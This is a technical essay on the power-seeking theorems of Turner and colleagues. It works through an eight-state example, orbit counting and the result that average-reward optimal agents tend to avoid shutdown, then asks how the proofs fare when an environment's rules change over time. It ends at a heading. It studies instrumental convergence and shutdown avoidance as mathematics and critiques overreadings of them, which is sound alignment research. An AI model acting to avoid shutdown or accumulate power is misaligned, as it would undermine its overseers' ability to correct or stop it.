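# Power-Seeking Theorems When the Rules of the Environment Change Over Time

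## What do the power-seeking theorems say about a world with fixed rules?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an ideal decision-maker behaves when its goal is unspecified. They belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. They formalize an older conjecture, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will find the same few things useful, such as resources or their own continued operation. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell argued for versions of it. Sceptics, including Yann LeCun, replied that the thesis attributes human drives to machines.

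*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) put the power-seeking thesis in a form that could be proved. In the final version, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues prove that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open and, over the long run, to avoid shutdown. The environments in these proofs have fixed rules, so an action that opens a door today will still open it a thousand steps later. Real environments are rarely so constant. How much of the theory carries over to changing rules depends on what the theorems establish for fixed rules, which is rather less than the usual summaries suggest.

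### A world with eight states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions and a transition function, T(s, a), which gives the chance of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on how the agent reached s.

A reward function r assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues leave it out of the model at first so they can study what happens across all possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Reward t steps ahead has weight γ to the power t, so at γ = 1/2 a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as the same reward now. A policy picks an action for each state, based only on that state and not on the time or how the agent got there. An optimal policy for r collects the largest discounted total of reward.

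Turner and colleagues illustrate all this with a small graph. They label its states with arrows; plainer names will do here.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| start | L0, R0 or shutdown |
| shutdown | shutdown only |
| L0 (entrance to the left room) | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 only |
| R0 (entrance to the right room) | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |

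Transitions in this world are deterministic, though the theorems also cover random ones. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't return. The two rooms are identical except for one arrow, which lets the agent stay in R2, whereas it must leave L2 as soon as it arrives. A state in which the agent can stay is called a 1-cycle, so L1, R1 and R2 are 1-cycles and L2 is not. Shutdown is also a 1-cycle, and it is a terminal state because no action leads out of it.

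To compare states by the futures they offer, we can describe each future by a policy's visit distribution, which is the discounted time the policy spends in each state. If an agent starts in L1 with γ = 1/2 and stays there forever, its discounted time in L1 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If it alternates between L1 and L2, its discounted time is 4/3 in L1 and 2/3 in L2. The policy's value is the sum of the discounted time in each state multiplied by that state's reward.

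F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s. It formalizes "the agent's options" and differs from a list of reachable states, since two policies may pass through the same states in different proportions. F(shutdown) has one member, and F(L1) has the two just described. F(R1) has three: stay in R1, alternate, or move to R2 and stay there.

Some of these futures are never the single best choice. For example, an agent that alternates between R1 and R2 would do better by staying in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call the visit distribution of such a future dominated. They write F_nd(s) for the set of remaining distributions, each of which is the single best choice for some reward function at some discount rate. In the left room, alternating is not dominated, because it is the best an agent can do there if L2 has a high reward.

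### POWER as average success

Power, on the philosophical account that Turner and colleagues adopt, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A natural measure of a state's power would therefore be the best value obtainable from it, averaged over many reward functions. Turner and colleagues make two corrections. They subtract the reward of the state in which the agent already stands, since it has no control over that. And they rescale, because the discounted total tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is POWER, written in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

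POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over r from D of [V_r(s, γ) − r(s)]

Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and V_r(s, γ) is the best value obtainable from s when the reward function is r. One can read POWER as the reward per step that an optimal agent would expect from the next step onwards, before learning its goal.

Turner and colleagues compute three values for the graph, with each state's reward an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has POWER 1/2, the average of one such number, because the agent gets whatever reward shutdown has. R1 has POWER 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two states and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. L1 has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is between the other two. From L1, the agent can have the better of L1 and L2 on its next step, but it will be in L1 on the step after that whichever it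 chose, and this pattern repeats. L1's POWER is about 0.61 when γ = 1/2 and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Power-seeking in this sense is a comparison between two actions at one moment, and it doesn't imply that the agent has a lasting drive for power. The comparison matters most when a choice is hard to undo. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the width of the reward range, which is close to zero for a patient agent (one with γ close to 1).

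But all these numbers depend on D. If D puts all its weight on the reward function that gives reward only in shutdown, then shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. To say that R1 really offers more than shutdown, one needs a claim that does not depend on a particular choice of D.

### Counting over orbits

The theorems define "most reward functions" by counting within orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions obtained by reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. One option is favoured over another "for most reward functions" when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. Turner and colleagues write this as ≥most, and apply the same reassignment to distributions D over reward functions, of which a single known reward function is a special case.

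The definition is stricter than the word "most" because it must hold in every orbit separately, without exceptions for special families of goals. It is also laxer because it allows a tie and doesn't count members that are indifferent between the two options.

Symmetry makes such counts provable. One set of futures contains a copy of another if it includes the other after some states are swapped in pairs. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the two futures in F(L1) into two of the three in F(R1), so F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1). F(L1) does not contain a copy of F(R1), because nothing in the left room matches moving to R2 and staying.

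**Proposition 6.6.** If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated future outside the copy of F_nd(s′), the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

States with more options have more POWER for most reward functions. The proof uses the swap, which turns each reward function that favours s′ into a different one that favours s. In the graph, R1 has more POWER than L1 for most reward functions, and both have more than shutdown, but each of these results compares only two states. Turner and colleagues point out that the reward functions that rank L1 above shutdown need not be the ones that rank R1 above L1, so it does not follow that most reward functions put all three states in that order.

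POWER describes a position, while a second result covers what the agent does. F(s | a) denotes the futures that begin at s with action a, and P_D(s, a, γ) denotes the probability that some optimal policy takes a at s for a reward function drawn from D.

**Proposition 6.9.** Suppose F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′).

1. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most reward functions, at every γ from 0 to 1.
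2. If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an exact equivalent) at s, then P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ), again at every γ from 0 to 1.

As before, the reverse inequalities fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if a offers a non-dominated future outside the copy. At the start state, going right and going left meet all these conditions. So for most reward functions, going right is optimal when the alternative is going left, however patient the agent is.

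### One orbit by hand

A reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other seven has an orbit of eight members, one for each state that could receive the 1. We can read the best first move for each member off the graph. The table below gives the results for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Its last column covers a second orbit, in which one state has reward 0 and the rest have reward 1. Neither count is in the paper, but both follow from the graph's arrows alone.

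| State singled out | Best first move if it alone has reward 1 | Best first move if it alone has reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| start | any | any |
| shutdown | shutdown | left or right |
| L0 | left | right or shutdown |
| L1 | left | right or shutdown |
| L2 | left | any |
| R0 | right | left or shutdown |
| R1 | right | any |
| R2 | right | any |

In the orbit with one good state, three members favour going left, three favour going right, one favours shutdown and one is indifferent. An agent that wants to be in L2 every other step is therefore no rarer in this orbit than one that wants to be in R2 at every step. This is compatible with Proposition 6.9, which guarantees only that at least as many members favour right as left, so "most" need not mean "a large majority".

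In the orbit with one bad state, going right is optimal and going left is not in two cases, when the bad state is L0 or L1. The reverse holds in one case, when the bad state is R0, and in the other five cases the rooms are equally good. The difference comes from the right room's extra arrow, which lets an agent avoid a bad R1 by staying in R2. An agent in the left room cannot avoid a bad L1, because L2 always leads back to it.

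### The long run, and shutdown

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 rely on symmetries that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. Whole futures must be exact copies, matching in every detour and delay. Turner and colleagues get more widely applicable results by considering an agent that optimizes only its average reward per step over an unlimited future. States it passes through temporarily don't affect that average, so the only thing that matters is the recurrent state distribution, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run.

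From the start, the agent can settle into six long-run patterns. It can end up permanently in shutdown, L1, R1 or R2, or it can split its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. The entrances L0 and R0 are not included because the agent passes through them only once.

**Theorem 6.13.** Let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of recurrent state distributions available from s. Suppose D₁ contains a copy of D₂, and the other non-dominated recurrent state distributions available from s share no states with those in D₁ or D₂. Then, for most reward functions, some member of D₁ earns at least as much average reward as every member of D₂. In symbols, P(D₁, average) ≥most P(D₂, average).

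This theorem also has a strict version, in which the reverse inequality fails if D₁ has a non-dominated member left over after D₂'s members are matched to members of D₁. If D₁ is the right room's three long-run futures and D₂ is the left room's two, the theorem implies that average-reward agents tend to end up in the right room.

By Corollary 6.14, if an agent starting from state s can settle permanently in state x or in some other state, then for most reward functions some long-run future other than settling in x is optimal for average reward. If the agent can also settle in a third state, it is not true that settling in x is optimal for most reward functions.

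Turner and colleagues use this corollary to argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown. The corollary itself concerns where agents end up. A robot idling in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle, for example, and the corollary implies that robots maximising average reward tend not to idle on that particular spot for ever, though they may well cross it. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter one. MDPs often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and in those models agents that maximise average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

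The eight-member orbit with one good state illustrates the corollary. Under average reward, four members favour avoiding shutdown (those that reward L1, L2, R1 or R2), one favours shutdown, and three are indifferent because they reward a state the agent cannot keep visiting. Turner and colleagues give a larger example using the video game Pac-Man, keeping its movement rules but discarding the usual score. If dying leads to a "game over" state, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, because staying alive leads to thousands of possible long-run futures.

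The restriction to average reward is easy to overlook. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical critique of these arguments, uses the same graph to conclude that at any discount rate most reward functions favour right over left and left over shutdown. The first comparison is correct, but the table shows that the second is not. When one state is bad, shutdown is optimal and going left is not in two cases (a bad L0 or L1), while the opposite is true in one (a bad shutdown state). Reward functions in that orbit therefore favour shutdown over left by two to one at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

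This example does not contradict any of the theorems. Proposition 6.9 does not apply to this pair, because an agent that shuts down is in the same state at every step from the first. Neither room contains a copy of that, because the agent has to go through an entrance before it can settle anywhere. The example does show that the argument for shutdown avoidance in this graph is about the long run. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the link between what is optimal for average reward and what is optimal at discount rates close to 1.

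It also shows that an action can lead to more POWER without being optimal more often. Going left leads to at least as much POWER as shutting down for most reward functions, as a swap of L1 with shutdown confirms, yet it is optimal less often in the orbit above. Turner and colleagues prove the general point with another small graph. Under independent uniform rewards and with γ at its limit of 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3. The other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 but is optimal with probability 2/3, so seeking POWER is not optimal for most goals in that graph. The two measures can differ because POWER is an average, which a few very good outcomes can raise, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is better than the alternatives.

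### From counts to predictions

All four results concern optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent can fully observe the current state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. POWER can also be misleading when applied to a limited agent. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. The paper's appendix therefore offers a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the optimality assumption with a weaker one about how easily a change in parameters changes the decision.

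A more serious limitation is that we can't predict what an agent will want just by counting reward functions. The theorems count every reassignment of the rewards in an orbit equally, but designers try to write down a good reward function, so some members of an orbit are far more likely to result than others. Turner and colleagues say this in a footnote and again in their discussion, adding that it may still be hard to identify the members that do not reward bad behaviour.

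Thorstad takes the point much further with two examples. In the first, a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Thorstad argues that this person is not lucky to have avoided the reversed values, and that listing more crimes against her does not make the person more dangerous, although it multiplies the reassignments that favour crime. In the second, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large, fully connected network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, and by the logic of Proposition 6.9 most reward functions now favour entering it. He argues that either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to begin with.

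This criticism seems right about reading the theorems as forecasts, though it would not undermine the mathematics, which takes the states as given and permits any reward on any of them. The count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states, and a forecast needs some account of which goals training is likely to produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) supply part of that account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They replace the orbit with the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, assume that the agent has learned a goal from that set, and find that the incentive to avoid shutdown is still likely to hold under some simplifying assumptions.

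The theorems also do not establish that an agent which seeks POWER takes it from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others.

The assumption that the transition function T(s, a) does not depend on the date has drawn much less comment than these. Each set F(s), orbit count and long-run average above relies on the arrows in the graph staying fixed. Suppose instead that the rule depends on the date t, so that T(s, a) becomes T_t(s, a), and that on some later date the agent loses the ability to stay in R2 and gains the ability to stay in L2. Call the fixed world in which one date's rule holds forever a snapshot. The right room contains a copy of the left in the early snapshot, and the reverse is true in the late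 one. An agent that begins at the start will live through both regimes, so the world it acts in is neither snapshot. Is it now optimal to go left or right under most reward functions, and do the theorems still apply?

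## Which steps of the proofs need the rules to stay fixed?

The central step of the proofs doesn't need fixed rules, but several supporting steps do. How the rules change determines which of those steps fail.

Some apparent changes in the rules disappear once a modeller describes the state more fully. For example, if a door is unlocked only by day and the state records only the agent's position, the door's behaviour changes every evening, but once the state also records the hour, the door follows one fixed rule. A modeller can treat other kinds of change the same way, though the drawbacks differ.

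| Kind of change | What the modeller adds to the state | When the enlarged model is finite |
|---|---|---|
| A known schedule, T_t(s, a) | The date | If the world ends on a known date, the schedule repeats, or the rules eventually stop changing |
| Random switching between regimes (sets of rules) that the agent can see | The current regime | If there are finitely many regimes and the chance of a switch depends only on the present state, regime and action |
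| Random switching that the agent cannot see | The agent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each regime | Usually only over a limited number of steps, because new evidence keeps producing new beliefs |
| One shift between training and deployment | Nothing, since there are two fixed models | If both models are |
| Change that the agent or others influence | The features they can alter | If those features have finitely many settings and the others respond by a fixed rule |
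| Endless change that follows a schedule but never repeats | The date | Never |

These are standard constructions. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (Pettet, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a non-stationary MDP as an ordinary MDP whose states have an extra time dimension. The paper adds that this can be trivial or difficult, depending on whether the task comes in episodes and whether the agent may explore along the time axis. It studies one-off shifts, as when a city trains a policy for placing ambulances and then meets unexpected congestion. After such a shift, the rules are fixed again, but they differ from the ones the agent trained on.

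An enlarged model with finitely many states is a finite MDP, so the published theorems apply to it unchanged. But the count is then over a larger family of goals, including goals that value the same room differently on different dates, and this may not be the family of interest. Keeping the original states and examining how the transition function is used in the proofs is more informative.

### The pairing argument

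Suppose an agent, in some state on some date, must choose between actions a and b. Let A be the set of futures open to it after a, and B the set open after b. A future x can be a visit distribution, a complete date-by-date record of states, or anything else that a reward function r can score. Let V(x, r) be that score. For a visit distribution, V is the value of the policy that produces it. The supremum, sup_A V(·, r), is the highest score in A, or the level that scores in A approach if no future attains it.

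Now let φ be a map that swaps some of the states in pairs. The argument requires φ to turn every future in A into a future in B, so that B contains a copy of A. It also requires that applying φ to both a future and a reward function leave the score unchanged: V(φx, φr) = V(x, r). For example, if L1 and R1 are swapped in both the agent's future and its reward function, the future gets the same score as before.

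Suppose that r favours a, which means that sup_A V(·, r) > sup_B V(·, r). Then:

sup_B V(·, φr) ≥ sup_A V(·, r) > sup_B V(·, r) ≥ sup_A V(·, φr)

The left-hand inequality holds because each x in A has a counterpart φx in B, and φx gets the same score under φr as x gets under r. We assumed the strict inequality in the middle. The right-hand inequality holds because swapping twice restores the original labels, so each x in A gets the same score under φr as its counterpart φx in B gets under r.

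Comparing the two ends shows that φr favours b. Every reward function that favours a therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours b. No two reward functions share a partner, because swapping again recovers the original function. So each orbit has at least as many members favouring b as favouring a, which is what "for most reward functions" means.

Turner and colleagues prove their results with a chain of the same form for probability distributions over reward functions. They state it for finite sets of futures and scores that are linear in the rewards, inside an MDP with fixed rules. The extension to changing rules is derived from their proof and is not a published theorem. The derivation is short because the transition function T appears in no line of the chain. T only determines beforehand which futures belong to A and which to B. The two sets may also be infinite, and V need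 not be a sum of rewards.

The orbit does have to be finite, because "at least as many" is not an informative count for an infinite orbit. In a world with eight states, an orbit has at most 8! = 40,320 members if the goals don't depend on the date, however long and irregular the schedule of rules is.

### Two rooms whose rules trade places

The argument settles the two-room example. The agent is at the start on date 0, in an entrance on date 1 and inside a room from date 2. The early rules apply to moves made on dates 0 to 3, and under them the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. From date 4, it can stay in L2 but not in R2. The following figures come from working through these rules by hand.

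An agent that wants to be in R2 as much as possible can be there on dates 2, 3 and 4, and on every second date from date 6. An agent that wants L2 can be there on date 2, has to spend date 3 in L1, and can then settle in L2 for good. Counting from date 0, the discounted time is:

| Discount rate | Most discounted time possible in L2 | Most discounted time possible in R2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.375 | about 0.458 |
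| γ = 0.9 | about 7.37 | about 4.99 |

The rooms are otherwise equal. At γ = 0.5, however well an agent can do in the left room for a given goal, it can do at least as well in the right room for the goal with left and right swapped. Going right is therefore favoured over going left for most reward functions. At γ = 0.9, the same reasoning shows that going left is favoured. The favoured direction changes at γ² = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.71.

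The chain holds here as long as no future in A, once relabelled, beats everything in B, so it does not need exact copies of futures. These results are also not just ties. The swap does not change the reward function that gives 1 to both L2 and R2 and 0 to everything else, so this function cannot be the partner of one that favours the other room. It tips its orbit towards right at γ = 0.5 and towards left at γ = 0.9.

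With the rules fixed, the early snapshot favours right and the late snapshot favours left however patient the agent is, but in the changing world the favoured direction depends on the agent's patience. If L2 and R2 had instead gained or lost the same options on the same dates, the original swap would have worked on every date and the right room would have kept its advantage.

### When a third option gets in the way

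So far we have compared a and b only with each other. An action is optimal only if it does at least as well as every other available action, and a third action may do better than both.

Turner and colleagues therefore impose a further condition on φ when they prove results about optimality. Once the surplus futures in B (those that are not copies of anything in A) are excluded, the swap must map the set of the agent's remaining options onto itself. Dominated futures can also be left out, since they never affect the best score. The condition matters because a and b must both be compared with the agent's third options. If a is optimal under r, its best future scores at least as well as any third option. For b to be optimal under φr, its best future must score at least as well as any third option under φr, and that follows only if the swap leaves the set of third options unchanged.

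A small example, again worked out by hand, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Action a leads through a corridor C1 to a state X, where the agent stays. Action b leads through a corridor C2 to a state Y, where it also stays. Swapping C1 with C2 and X with Y turns each action into the other. A third action goes straight to Y. Suppose one of the five states has reward 1 and the others 0. If the reward is in X or C1, a is optimal and b is not. If it is in C2, b is optimal and a is not. If it is in Y, only the third action is optimal, and if it is in the starting state, all three actions are equally good. So a is optimal when b is not in two cases, and b is optimal when a is not in only one, although B contains a copy of A.

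When the rules are fixed, it is enough to check for such shortcuts once. When they change, a shortcut breaks the pairing even if it is open only on the date the agent chooses.

### What fixed rules contribute

The central argument doesn't use fixed rules, but the theorems assume them because three other parts of the theory depend on them.

One step that needs fixed rules is reducing the agent's options to a finite list. Turner and colleagues build F(s) from stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many of these. In a fixed MDP, this restriction doesn't lower the best achievable return, because every reward function has a stationary policy that is optimal from all states at once. The proof about POWER relies on this fact. When the rules change, the restriction can lower the best achievable return a great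 deal. For example, if a door in a hall leads to a vault on date 10 and into a pit on every other date, the sensible plan is to wait until date 10 and then go through. A stationary policy can't follow this plan because it must either always wait or always go.

If policies can depend on the date and the future is endless, there are infinitely many policies. A best future still exists if the agent discounts, because events far enough ahead count for arbitrarily little and there are only finitely many plans for any finite stretch of dates. The weak inequalities still hold, because the pairing argument can use all of A and B without singling out the non-dominated futures.

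Turner and colleagues prove the strict versions, in which the reverse inequality fails, with a distribution that draws every state's reward independently from the same range. Reassigning rewards among states doesn't change this distribution, so its orbit has one member. A surplus future that is uniquely best for some reward functions then gives b a strict advantage. Their proof that a non-dominated future always attains the best score covers only finite sets. In a changing world, one would have to extend that result or find a suitable reward function directly, as with the one that values L2 and R2 equally.

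Fixed rules also guarantee that certain limits exist. When the rules are fixed and the policy is stationary, the same table of transition probabilities applies at every step, so the discounted time in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Turner and colleagues use a consequence of this, due to Steven Lippman: as γ varies, the ranking of two futures can flip at most 2n + 1 times, where n is the number of states. Optimal policies therefore stop changing as γ gets close enough to 0 or 1, and the theorems can cover those limits. Recurrent state distributions are well defined for the same reason. If the table changes from step to step, neither the formula nor the limits are guaranteed. For example, if an agent is moved back and forth between two states for ever longer spells, the fraction of time it spends in each has no long-run average.

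Finally, fixed rules make it easier to find a swap, because one can compare the two rooms arrow by arrow and any match is permanent. When the rules change, a single swap φ has to work for whole futures that run through every regime. In the rooms example, checking this took a calculation, and the answer depended on γ. Turner and colleagues warn that even in fixed worlds, irregular randomness can make the symmetry that Theorem 6.13 relies on hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of long-run futures that are only "almost similar" to future work. If each part of an environment drifts in its own way, exact symmetries will be rare. This seems a more serious obstacle to applying the theory than infinite sets of policies, which are mostly a technical nuisance.

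### How much of this is already in print

Turner has since taken a similar view of his own results. He wrote that the theorems are about how likely one set of options is to contain something optimal compared with a larger set, and that they "were never about" MDPs.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a general form of the pairing step that doesn't refer to an environment's rules. It applies to any procedure whose choice depends on a parameter θ, which may or may not be a reward function. If a single permutation turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B, then in every orbit at least as many parameters favour B as favour A. In one example that doesn't involve value, a procedure receives a number from 1 to 6 and picks A only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number turns the only input that favours A into one that favours B. The chain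 of inequalities above in effect checks that choosing by best available score meets the permutation condition, whether or not the rules change. There seems to be no theorem identifying which changing worlds have the required permutation.

As of autumn 2026, it appears that nobody has published a power-seeking theorem for a general time-dependent transition function T_t. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes close. He replaces MDPs with finite decision trees, in which every choice has its own branches, so the same action can have different consequences on different dates. But his agents value only the final outcome, and the trees must end. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions about training, and small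 grid-based environments for reinforcement learning. The list does not include environments with changing rules.

Turner's early post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* (2020) already omitted the possibility that the rules might change over time when it reviewed the simplifying assumptions of his first results. It marked three assumptions as relaxed: that the agent is infinitely farsighted, that the environment is deterministic, and that it is Markov. Optimality and a finite, fully observable environment remained as assumptions.

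The relaxed Markov assumption in Turner's post does not generally cover rules that change over time. The post allows environments in which the next state depends on the last n states, and converts them into ordinary MDPs, for example by treating each run of n states as a single state. With eight states and n = 2, there are at most 64 such runs. This handles a door that jams if someone has just used it, but not the two rooms. An agent that has just moved from R1 to R2 can stay there at date 3 but not at date 8, even though its last two states are the same in both cases. A longer memory helps only if it reaches back far enough to reveal the date, and for any fixed n the change could come later than that. The obvious fix is to put the date into the state.

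## Does adding the date to the state restore the theorems?

Adding the date to the state restores the published theorems whenever the enlarged model is finite, but the goals being counted then include ones that depend on the date. If only goals that ignore the date are counted, a result can fail in the changing world even though it holds under each date's rules separately.

A four-state world is enough to show this. One state, Off, is permanent. The other three, a, b and c, are living states, and the agent starts in a on date 0. On even dates every living state leads to b or c, and on odd dates every living state leads to a. The agent can also switch itself off on any date. All figures for this alternating world come from working through its rules by hand, not from a published source.

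An agent that stays alive is in a on every even date and in b or c on every odd date. Suppose its goal is date-blind, so that each state has a single reward (r_a for a, and so on). Living then earns a long-run average of (r_a + max(r_b, r_c))/2 per step, because the agent can pick the better of b and c each time. Switching off earns r_Off. Except where rewards are discounted, a goal "favours living" if living has the higher long-run average.

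### Putting the date into the state

The construction replaces each state s with pairs (s, t), one for each date. An action in (s, t) always leads to a pair with date t + 1, and it reaches (s′, t + 1) with the probability that the transition function of date t gives to s′. These probabilities depend only on the current pair and the action, so the enlarged world is an MDP with fixed rules, although the original world is not.

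*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019), the source of the term "snapshot", describes a changing world in the same way. Exploring along the time axis is difficult, which is a problem for learning. The power-seeking theorems avoid this problem because they concern optimal policies, but only by considering an agent that acts on the correct schedule for every future date.

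Dated states also let a stationary policy wait for the door, which leads to the vault only on date 10, because standing in the hall on date 9 and standing there on date 10 are now different states. Such a policy amounts to a sequence of policies, one per date. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) proves that a sequence with no randomising is optimal, even if the dates never end. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and suitable discounting. In the paper's grid world with changing rules, ordinary Q-learning (which learns one value for each state and action) failed to find the optimal route, while versions adapted to the paper's framework found it.

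### Schedules that keep the enlarged world finite

The enlarged world stays finite if the world ends on a known date, the schedule repeats, or the rules eventually stop changing, but the useful theorems differ from case to case.

*Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) turns a problem with N stages into an endless one by treating each pair of a state and a stage as a state and adding one more, Sink, where the process stays after the last stage. If the alternating world ends after date 2, this gives 12 pairs and Sink.

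Proposition 6.6, the result about POWER, applies directly. From b on date 1 the agent can reach either a or Off on date 2, but from Off it can reach only Off. Swapping (b, 1) with (Off, 1) turns the single future available from (Off, 1) into one of the two available from (b, 1). So for most reward functions on the enlarged world, being in b on date 1 gives more POWER than being off.

The sink makes other results harder to use. Every future ends there, so the enlarged world has only one recurrent state distribution, and there are no others to compare it with using Theorem 6.13. Part 2 of Proposition 6.9, which concerns how often an action is optimal, requires that no third action lead to the states reachable through the two actions being compared. With a shared sink, that condition fails whenever the agent has a genuine third action, such as going to c.

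The pairing argument still works, because it requires only that the swap leave the agent's other options unchanged. Swapping (b, 1) with (Off, 1) doesn't affect any future that goes through c. So for most reward functions on the enlarged world, going to b on date 0 is optimal when the alternative is switching off. The partner of a reward function that favours switching off at once may be one that favours visiting b and switching off one step later.

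If the rules repeat every N time steps, the state need only record the position in the cycle, not the full date. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with two states and a cycle of two steps. In state 1, the chance of staying put is 1/4 on even steps and 3/4 on odd steps. Adding "even" or "odd" to the state produces a process with four states. From (1, even), it moves to (1, odd) with probability 1/4 and to (2, odd) with probability 3/4. Every move in this process switches between even and odd.

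Aniket and Chattopadhyay (2022), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP*, apply the same construction to a decision problem with average reward, in which both rewards and transitions vary over the cycle. In two small simulated worlds, with cycles of 5 and 15 steps, their learning algorithm earned more reward than competing algorithms that did not use the cycle. But with the position recorded in the state, their bound on the reward lost while learning grows in proportion to the cycle length N.

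The alternating world repeats every two dates, so its enlarged version has eight states. An agent that starts in (a, even) has three long-run patterns available:

- half its time in (a, even) and half in (b, odd)
- half its time in (a, even) and half in (c, odd)
- half its time in (Off, even) and half in (Off, odd).

Swapping (Off, even) with (a, even) and (Off, odd) with (b, odd) turns the Off pattern into the first living pattern. The two living patterns therefore contain a copy of the Off pattern, and there are no other patterns. This satisfies the conditions of Theorem 6.13, so living is favoured for most reward functions on the enlarged world. The pattern through c has no counterpart among the Off patterns, so the strict version also holds, and the reverse inequality fails.

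We need the theorem itself here because its corollary about shutdown no longer applies. Corollary 6.14 concerns 1-cycles, states in which an agent can remain, and the enlarged world has none. Even an agent that has switched off keeps moving between two states, (Off, even) and (Off, odd). Aniket and Chattopadhyay point out that an agent can return to a given pair only after N steps. The planning routine they based their algorithm on doesn't work on such regular loops, so they had to add an artificial chance of staying put, which leaves the average reward unchanged.

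If the rules stop changing on date K, the modeller can label dates 0 to K − 1 separately and use a single label, "late", for date K and every later date. With n states, this makes n(K + 1) state-label pairs. The earlier example, in which two rooms trade places, has 8 states and settles on date 4, so its enlarged world has 8 × 5 = 40 states. If the alternating world settles into its even-date rule, the agent can then stay in b, c or Off for ever, and the corollary about 1-cycles applies again. Each state also has only one reward from date K onwards, so the long-run goal is date-blind.

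### A schedule that never repeats

If the rules keep changing without repeating or settling, the enlarged world has infinitely many states. It's still an MDP with fixed rules, but counting within orbits no longer works.

For example, suppose that living states lead to b or c on dates that are square numbers (0, 1, 4, 9 and so on) and to a on all other dates. The gaps between the square numbers keep growing, so this schedule never repeats. Take the goal that gives reward 1 to Off on every date from 1 onwards, and 0 to everything else. Its orbit contains every goal that gives reward 1 to infinitely many dated states and 0 to infinitely many others. There are as many members that make it best to switch off on date 0 as there are real numbers, and the same number make it best to stay alive. It is therefore true that at least as many members favour living as favour Off, but the reverse is also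 true.

Counting still works in a few orbits. Suppose the agent discounts future reward and only one dated state has a reward. Switching off on date 0 is strictly better only if that state is (Off, 1), while staying alive is strictly better for infinitely many other choices of the state. But the definition of "for most reward functions" requires a meaningful comparison in every orbit.

Individual goals can still be paired when the date is added to the state. For each date t from 1 onwards, the pairing swaps (Off, t) with the living state that the agent would occupy on date t if it stayed alive and always preferred b to c. This turns the future in which the agent switches off at once into one in which it never does. With discounting and bounded rewards, every goal that favours switching off on date 0 therefore has a partner that favours staying alive, and no two goals share a partner. A state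 can be swapped only with another from the same date, because a state visited on date t always has weight γ^t.

One can also replace counting with probability. Suppose we reshuffle each date's four rewards uniformly at random among that date's four states, independently of every other date. Whatever the original goal was, the reshuffled goal is at least as likely to favour staying alive on date 0 as switching off, because the pairing swap is one of these reshuffles, and applying it to a uniformly random reshuffle gives another uniformly random reshuffle. This is a reasonable substitute for "most", though it requires choosing a probability distribution over reshuffles, which a finite orbit does not.

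### The goals that come with the date

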